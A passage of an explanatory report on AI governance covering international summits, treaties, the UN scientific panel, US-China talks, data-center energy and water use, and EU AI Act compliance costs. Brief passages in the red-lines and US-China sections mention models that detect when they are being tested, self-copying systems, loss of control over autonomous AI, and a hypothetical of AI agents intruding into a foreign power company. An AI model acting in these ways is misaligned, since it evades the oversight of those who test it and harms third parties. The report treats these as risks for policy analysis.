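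Reynolds is right that a British law could not control what companies build in California or Hangzhou, but a country can set conditions for serving its own market, as the EU and South Korea do. How much it can demand in practice depends on the size of that market. A developer may accept tests to keep its European customers but withhold a model from a smaller country that requires more.

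## 2023 to 2026: summits, treaties and the United Nations

A country that regulates AI on its own can still be harmed by models that companies build elsewhere. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). A country that slows its own developers may also fall behind rivals that don't. Since 2023 governments have sought common rules through summits, a treaty and the United Nations, but no international agreement in force limits which models anyone may build.

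### When a promise of restraint holds

Suppose countries A and B can each restrain their developers, for instance by requiring long safety tests, or let them race. The made-up numbers below show how much each government values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race. But whatever B does, A gains a point by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so an unenforced promise of restraint fails. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

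Verification can rescue the promise. Suppose B has a probability q of detecting a violation early, and starts racing too when it does. Cheating is then worth, on average,

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q.

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so A keeps it if q exceeds 1/3. Inspectors can therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating. But if A values winning the race at 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9q, and q must exceed 7/9, or about 78 percent. Governments that expect AI to bring decisive power therefore need much better verification.

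Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. If A thinks it might lose control of its own AI and values racing alone at only 2, it will restrain its developers as long as it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Both governments may then keep a promise even without penalties for breaking it, and shared scientific evidence helps because it can convince them that the danger is real.

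Limits on AI development are difficult to verify. A large data center is easy to find by its size and power use, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Better training methods also reduce how much hardware a violator has to hide.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but accepted no specific duties. The declaration mattered mainly because both the United States and China signed it.

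| Summit | Endorsed the main joint text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

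The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, according to Britain's science and technology department, DSIT.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies made safety pledges, and ministers promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, aiming to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November, and any test methods its members share provide a modest form of verification.

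The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. It called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable, and included little on safety. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States did not sign. Britain also refused, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The largest announcements in Paris were France's €109 billion in planned private investment and a European Commission plan to mobilize €200 billion. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, observed that in the wake of the summit, trade wars and the US-China race, the emphasis had moved from safety and regulation to rapid adoption.

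India named its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and organized it around access to AI, skills, economic growth and energy efficiency as well as trust. The summit's New Delhi declaration is voluntary, so the United States could sign it without changing any policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. India's government counted more than $250 billion in investment pledges for AI infrastructure.

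The change of subject was partly reasonable. Few poorer countries had a say at Bletchley, and a government whose schools and hospitals cannot get AI tools may worry more about that than about the dangers of a model its companies could never afford to train. But the summits began as an attempt to manage dangerous models, and by 2026 they had stopped trying to set common limits on them.

### The G7's Hiroshima Process

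The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started its own talks on AI in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. On October 30, it adopted principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including testing models before release, reporting incidents, securing model weights and marking AI-generated content.

Since February 2025 the OECD has run a system through which companies report how they follow the code. The developer of the example model could report on its safety tests, and a customer could compare that report with a rival's. The OECD publishes the reports but does not audit them, so a company can make its practices sound better than they are.

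The G7 updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the texts its leaders adopted the following month at Évian, France, did not mention the process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders promised chatbots suited to the user's age and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The heads of several AI companies joined them for lunch.

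### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the council's secretary general. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate the treaty, which opened for signature on September 5, 2024.

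The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that

- keep AI consistent with human rights;
- prevent the use of AI to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions;
- protect human dignity and individual autonomy;
- provide transparency and oversight suited to the risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content;
- make someone accountable for harm.

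Later articles cover discrimination, privacy, reliability and remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates. Governments must also assess risks and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

The word "maintain" makes these duties easier to meet. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that existing laws can be enough and that the treaty creates no new human rights. It mentions staff recruitment as one use that can affect rights, but Britain could ratify the treaty and argue that its equality and data protection laws already cover the hiring tool, in which case a rejected British applicant would gain little from the treaty.

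The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The United States had pushed for such leeway during the negotiations. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl. The principles therefore apply if a Ukrainian city uses the hiring tool, but if a private employer there uses it, the applicant's protection depends on what measures Ukraine considers appropriate.

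Governments also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defense. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights. A government could therefore let a company train the example model with no safety measures and still comply with the treaty.

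Parties must report on what they have done, and their representatives will meet to discuss it, but the treaty has no court or fines. The older European Convention on Human Rights is still more useful to Europeans because it has a court, and Dutch judges relied on it when they struck down the SyRI legislation.

The AI treaty is not yet in force. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, on May 15, 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU does not count as a member state. Fifteen member states, all outside the EU, have signed. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the last required ratification, so even if the remaining ratifications came in December 2026, it would not be in force until April 2027.

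### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly moved more slowly, starting with shared evidence and discussion. On August 26, 2025, it created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments through a resolution adopted without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bars both from dealing with military AI.

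The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarize the research in a report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Despite the US vote, the panel includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese researchers.

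The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on July 1, 2026. The panel (2026) estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the leading models and depend on systems they cannot inspect. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

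It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. The panel's yearly reporting schedule is an example. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next report. The panel plans shorter papers in between, on subjects such as child safety.

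Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Tanner and colleagues report that in written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims can support each other, since a country needs AI experts both to build a good model and to check a foreign one. But a government that mainly wants chips and training courses has little reason to offend the countries that supply them by demanding limits on frontier models.

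The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its two chairs but no commitments. A second Dialogue will follow in New York in May 2027, and its chairs must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the arrangement. Supporters value a forum where countries outside the G7 can speak on equal terms. Skeptics at a Brookings discussion later that month found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear.

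### The call for red lines

More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked the UN's members for something firmer. The journalist Maria Ressa presented their Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Its suggestions included prohibiting AI from launching nuclear weapons and banning systems that copy themselves without permission.

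Governments with very different political systems can agree on a short list of prohibitions more easily than on a full AI law. Bans on particular uses are simpler than a ban on self-copying models, because a government knows whether it has connected an AI system to its weapons. A ban on self-copying models would depend on laboratory tests, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

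By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement. Ressa and Bengio now co-chair the UN's scientific panel, but the panel is not allowed to recommend red lines or any other policy. The EU's AI Act prohibits some of the uses that concerned the signatories, such as social scoring, but only where the Act applies.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons separately from other AI rules, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty of 1980. The discussions began in 2014, and in 2019 the governments adopted 11 nonbinding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

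Progress was slow because the talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Supporters of new rules want to ban weapons that people cannot adequately control and restrict the rest. The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians, is enough. Critics reply that a commander cannot judge whether an attack is lawful without knowing what the weapon will target.

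On November 21, 2026, governments at a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Verification will be hard because an army could turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one with a software update after inspectors leave.

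### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power that the UN panel counted, so an agreement between them could achieve more than a broad declaration. Their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not set up a way to verify this.

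During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Donald Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

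An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it does not restrain anyone. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation could help if Beijing believed it. A promise of restraint would also require a way for the two governments to check each other's training runs, and they have not announced one.

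### Proposals for a global body

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way to share technology and cooperate on innovation, which appeals to countries that cannot afford to develop AI alone. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which works to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Neither group sets safety limits for frontier models.

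Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum in which countries would set common AI standards. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, according to Hemmadi (2026). The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor risks and coordinate standards for banks. Its standards are not legally binding, but its members, which include the United States and China, put them into national law and review one another's progress. An AI board could start the same way, without waiting years for a treaty.

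In November, European nonprofits including The Future Society and CeSIA, two organizers of the red lines call, urged EU leaders to support the Canadian plan (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to learn to verify what developers declare about their training compute and test results.

The EU is pursuing a wider pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. European officials hope Trump will be more willing to agree after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but it cannot negotiate a pact itself if Trump does not want one.

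Another difficulty is deciding which countries to include. After the G7 meeting, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies". A group of democracies would agree more easily without China, but its members would still fear that Chinese developers would overtake them if they slowed down.

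## 2024 to 2026: electricity, water and data centers

While national governments negotiated over AI models, states and towns began to regulate data centers. These buildings hold the servers that train and run AI, as well as those for ordinary websites, company databases and video services. Researchers had estimated the energy used to train language models since 2019, but the subject got little political attention until the chatbot boom sent companies looking for land, water and electricity. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists environmental protection among its aims, and the Paris summit statement of 2025 called for sustainable AI. By 2026 Americans were voting on whether to allow data centers in their towns.

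### The world total

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. That was 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In April 2026 the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* projected that data centers would use about 945 TWh in 2030. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies and attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities.

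AI's present share is less certain. The IEA expects data centers built around AI chips to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies at most 155 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of data centers' total. The research firm Gartner has a similar estimate for AI servers, 31 percent of the total in 2026, cited in *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026). Both figures cover only specialized AI equipment, so they leave out AI that runs on ordinary servers.

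Nobody meters all the world's data centers. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and estimates a server's average power as

P = (P_max − P_idle) × u + P_idle

where P_max is the power it draws at full load, P_idle the power it draws when idle, and u the share of its capacity in use. The agency then multiplies by the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, because cooling and power conversion take electricity too. This ratio averaged 1.38 worldwide in 2025. A server that draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 3 when idle averages 7.2 kilowatts at 60 percent use, or 9.9 with cooling and other overheads. At 40 percent use, the figure with overheads is 8.0 kilowatts, about a fifth less. The IEA bases its utilization rates on US estimates, so an error in them would affect the totals for every region.

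Forecasts are also uncertain. In April the IEA's cases for 2030 ranged from 833 TWh, if investment slows, to 1,008 TWh, if people adopt AI faster. The November projection is already close to the top of that range. Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh by 2030, although its 2025 figure of 447 TWh was lower than the IEA's.

### The cost of one query

A single question to a chatbot uses very little of this. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power supplies of the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips took 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06, and idle backup machines and building overheads 0.02 each. At a billion prompts a day, that comes to

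0.24 Wh × 10^9 × 365 ≈ 8.8 × 10^10 Wh, or 0.09 TWh a year.

This is about 0.02 percent of what data centers used in 2025.

The calculation probably understates the energy used by even Google's text prompts, because a total depends on the mean and Google published the median. The researchers chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. If 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the other ten require long reasoning and use 4.7 Wh each, the mean is 0.69 Wh, nearly three times the median.

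Google's figure also leaves out images, video and model training. Bahi collected 134 published estimates for different tasks and adjusted them so that they all counted the same equipment.

| Task | Typical energy | Range | A billion times a day, for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 0.12 TWh |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 0.44 TWh |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 1.7 TWh |
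| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 45 TWh |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 55 TWh |

The last two rows matter most for total demand but have the weakest evidence. No company has published measurements for its best video models or agents, and Bahi's agent figures come from two analysts' logs of their own use. For video, *Measured from the feed* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 100 Wh, which includes a share of the energy used for training. If a billion people each asked 20 short questions and gave ten tasks to an agent every day, they would use almost as much electricity as Gartner expects all data centers to use in 2026.

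Training the example model once takes 10,000 chips 84 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, training uses about 28 gigawatt-hours, as much as answering a billion of Google's median prompts a day for almost four months. Across the industry, the IEA finds that running models now takes more energy than training them.

AI is quickly becoming more energy-efficient. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025. But cheaper answers encourage people to use AI more and companies to offer longer tasks, so the IEA still expects total demand to rise.

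### Large effects in a few places

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that data centers will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Unlike electric cars, they are concentrated in a few places. In some states and metropolitan areas they already use 20 to 30 percent of the electricity. The IEA examined 21 very large AI data centers under construction in the United States and found 19 within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Once complete, each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households.

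**Household bills.** A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a power system costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 TWh from spare capacity, the same costs are spread over more sales and the price falls to 8.3 cents. If it needs new lines and power plants that cost $400 million a year, and all customers share the expense, the price rises to 11.7 cents.

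The evidence on electricity prices is also mixed. Between 2019 and 2024, prices generally did not rise more in US states where demand grew faster. But state averages can hide local effects, and much of the data center construction came after that period. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for being available at peak times. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, the maximum allowed. For a household responsible for 2 kilowatts of peak demand, the monthly cost would rise from under $2 to about $20 if its supplier passed on the full amount. PJM's independent market monitor named expected data center demand as a key cause, although delays in connecting new power plants and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

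Customers can also end up paying for unused equipment if a utility builds it for data centers that never open. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centers, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts, and many of the proposed projects will never be built.

**Water.** Many data centers evaporate water to carry away heat. Elsworth and colleagues at Google estimate that the median prompt uses 0.26 milliliters. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use 260,000 liters. They also cite 45 milliliters for a typical answer from the French company Mistral AI, over 170 times as much. The higher figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, while Google counted only cooling water at its data centers and left out the water that power plants evaporate.

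A small amount of water per prompt can still add up to a large share of one town's supply, as with electricity. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, before chatbots became popular. The city had sued a newspaper to keep the figure secret. Google now plans to cool new sites with air where water is scarce, but air cooling generally uses more electricity.

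**Air pollution.** Connecting to the grid can take years, so some developers build their own gas-fired power plants, which emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI began running gas turbines in 2024 without an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, after an environmental group photographed 35 on the site. Two days of testing for the city in June 2025 found none of the ten pollutants measured at dangerous levels. However, the tests did not cover ozone, the main component of smog, and were too brief to show much about the effects of years of exposure.

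### Rules for models and rules for buildings

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but it does not limit that consumption. Providers may base the estimate on the computing power used. The example model's developer would add its 28 gigawatt-hours to the documentation it keeps for the AI Office, but would not have to publish the figure. The Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems do not cover energy consumption, so the software firm behind the hiring tool has nothing to report. This omission matters little, because reading 10,000 applications takes 29 kilowatt-hours, about what an American home uses in a day, if each takes 2.9 Wh, Bahi's figure for a chat about a long document.

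A separate EU energy law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year on their energy and water use, their share of renewable energy and the heat they reuse. The EU publishes only combined figures, and operators do not have to report how much of their electricity goes to AI.

US states regulate data centers mainly as large electricity users. From January 2027, Virginia will put customers above 25 megawatts with steady demand in their own price class, with minimum charges, exit fees and long contracts. If a data center uses less power than it reserved, its owner will bear more of the cost. A 2025 Oregon law also requires a separate class for users above 20 megawatts. A Texas law passed the same year requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests for electric service elsewhere in the state, and lets the grid operator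 have their power cut in an emergency. States also use tax breaks to compete for data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion for Texas's sales tax exemption.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures by type.

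| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory vote for data centers | 7 | Rejected |
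| Permission for data centers on particular land | 5 | Rejected |
| Terms for talks with a data center company | 1 | Rejected |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

The industry's side won only in Harwood. Nine of the measures were advisory, and towns facing a proposed data center are not typical of the country. Still, 71 percent of Ohioans in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Many winning candidates in the midterm elections had also promised restrictions (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026).

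In Grove City, Ohio, voters must approve any project that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or take over 500,000 gallons of water daily. The cluster that trains the example model draws about 14 megawatts, so it would be under the electricity limit. A rejected developer can also build in the next town, which then collects the property taxes while the same regional grid supplies the electricity.

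### Energy law or AI law

A kilowatt-hour puts the same load on the grid whether a server uses it to answer a prompt or to stream a film, which is a good reason to leave the problem to energy and planning law. Utility regulators already meter large customers and can set stricter terms where the grid is crowded, without needing to know what the servers are doing. A company that rents out data center space often cannot see its tenants' work, so it would struggle to comply with a rule that applied only to AI.

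But a data center's electricity meter cannot show how much energy a particular model uses. An employer choosing between two hiring tools cannot compare their electricity use, and grid planners cannot tell how much future demand will come from agents or video. The IEA notes that none of the companies that published energy figures per query has explained how it will divide its planned capacity among such uses. A requirement for providers to publish this information would fit in AI law, because they have the data. The law would have to specify how to measure energy use, since the estimate for Google's median prompt is either 0.10 or 0.24 Wh, depending on which machines are counted.

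A legal limit on energy per prompt would be much less useful. It would discourage long agent tasks, even ones that replace hours of other computer work, and total consumption could still grow as people sent more prompts. Limits and charges fit better in energy and planning law, and disclosure requirements in AI law. The EU roughly follows this division but keeps the most useful figures confidential.

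Defenders of AI reply that it can reduce energy use and emissions elsewhere, such as by running factories and power grids more efficiently. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, known uses could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 percent of the energy the world's consumers use. That is about 3,600 TWh, three times the electricity the agency expects data centers to use that year, though much of the saving would be in fuel. The agency expects data centers' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total.

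The savings depend on companies adopting these tools, and the IEA's survey of energy firms found that the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Economic growth driven by AI could also raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent, enough to cancel the savings. Many industrial tools run on small specialized models, so their savings do not justify the electricity that chatbots and video generators use. Cutting gas use at a factory in Germany also does not reduce the water that data centers take from a town's supply in Oregon.

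## 2024 to 2026: the cost of rules and the EU's postponement

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. The European Commission had asked Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to write it. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, according to Legal Dive. He also named the GDPR and the AI Act among the obstacles to European AI. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties.

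### The argument that rules hold Europe back

Draghi praised the aims of both laws but warned that the laws' complexity, overlaps and inconsistencies could hurt European AI companies, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms. Lawfare reports that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies call regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge. National authorities may also interpret the same law differently, so a firm that has satisfied the Spanish regulator may need new legal advice before it sells in Poland.

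American companies received 61 percent of worldwide funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent, according to ANSA (2024). Regulation is only one possible cause of the gap Draghi described. His report also found that about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act applied yet in 2017. Energy prices may also contribute. Electricity in Europe can cost two to three times as much as in the United States, and natural gas up to five times as much, according to Fortune (2026).

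Evidence about the AI Act itself is largely anecdotal. *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants the Act repealed, gives two examples. The American startup Scale AI chose London over the EU for an office, and Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing regulatory concerns. But Meta's main dispute at the time was over the GDPR and the company's use of Europeans' posts for training. Apple also delayed its AI features in the EU in 2024, but blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These cases show that EU rules can delay products, but they provide little evidence about the AI Act.

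The AI Act's effect on investment would be difficult to measure properly. The Act covers all EU countries at once, so no member state can serve as a comparison. Most of its duties have not started. The chatbot boom also changed AI investment everywhere while the EU was writing the law, so an economist who compared European and American investment before and after 2024 would struggle to separate the law's effect from the boom's.

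### What compliance costs

In 2021 the Commission estimated that a provider of high-risk AI would pay at most about €10,000 to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The estimate assumed that the company already followed standard business procedures. The largest possible extra cost is a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls design, testing and corrections. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had worked on the Commission's estimate. Its paper *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry argument for changing the Act in The Parliament Magazine, uses higher figures.

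| Company's situation | Initial cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Already follows standard procedures | Up to €10,000, sometimes plus €3,000–7,500 | Not separately estimated |
| Needs a new quality management system | €193,000–330,000 for the system | €71,400 |
| Has 50 workers and makes AI for regulated products (industry figure) | €320,000–600,000 | Up to €150,000 |

If the software firm behind the hiring tool has revenue of €20 million and no quality management system, then at the top of the CEPS range a system would cost €401,400 in the first year, or 2 percent of revenue, and about 0.4 percent a year afterwards. A startup with revenue of €1 million would spend 40 percent of it in the first year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out on the grounds that most AI companies already had such systems. A young software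 firm is less likely to have one than a medical device maker.

Independent assessment adds to the cost. The testing company BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the Act, so a ten-day assessment would cost €23,900. The software firm does not pay this fee because providers of employment software assess themselves.

Estimates for the whole economy depend mainly on how much AI counts as high-risk. The Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, claimed in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. It apparently took a compliance cost of 17 percent from the CEPS study and applied it to all AI investment, which implies investment of about €176 billion. CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. On that assumption, the cost is

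€176 billion × 0.10 × 0.17 ≈ €3 billion.

Even this figure is too high if companies already do part of the required work, such as testing for accuracy. The Commission's range of 5 to 15 percent for the high-risk share gives a result of €1.5 billion to €4.5 billion.

All these figures are forecasts. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says there are still "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses. It also reports a survey of companies that had volunteered to prepare for the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80 percent higher if technical standards were not ready, and another 27 percent expected an increase of 20 to 50 percent. Companies have a reason to give high estimates to a government that is considering a delay, but it is plausible that missing standards would raise costs, because every provider would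 have to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the nearest comparison, because it also placed broad duties on technology companies and has applied for much longer. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

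The fall in new apps may matter more than the exits, since many apps that leave a store have few users. Because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, fewer launches also mean fewer successful apps. If one new app in 1,000 becomes popular, a fall from 100,000 launches to 50,000 would mean 50 fewer popular apps. Janssen and colleagues built this idea into an economic model of the app market and estimated that, in the long run, the GDPR reduces both app use and the value users get from apps by about a third.

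The study measures the losses but not the value of the privacy people gained. An app that closed because it made money by selling location data counts as a loss, even though the law was meant to discourage that business. The study also relies mainly on comparing the periods before and after the law took effect, and Google was tightening its own rules for developers at the time.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the American firms. Demirer and colleagues calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. Draghi used the same figure in a September 2025 speech, as Slaughter and May reports. The figure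 refers only to the cost of data, which is a small part of most firms' total costs. Some of the fall in storage was also intended, because the GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need.

These studies are good evidence that a broad technology law can deter small companies, but their percentages do not apply to the AI Act. The GDPR applied to almost every app that handled Europeans' personal data, including free apps made by one developer. The AI Act's costly duties apply to a minority of AI systems, and many of those are sold to employers, banks and hospitals that can pay more for a compliant product. The Act could still discourage a startup from entering the market for hiring software.

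### New York's audit law for hiring tools

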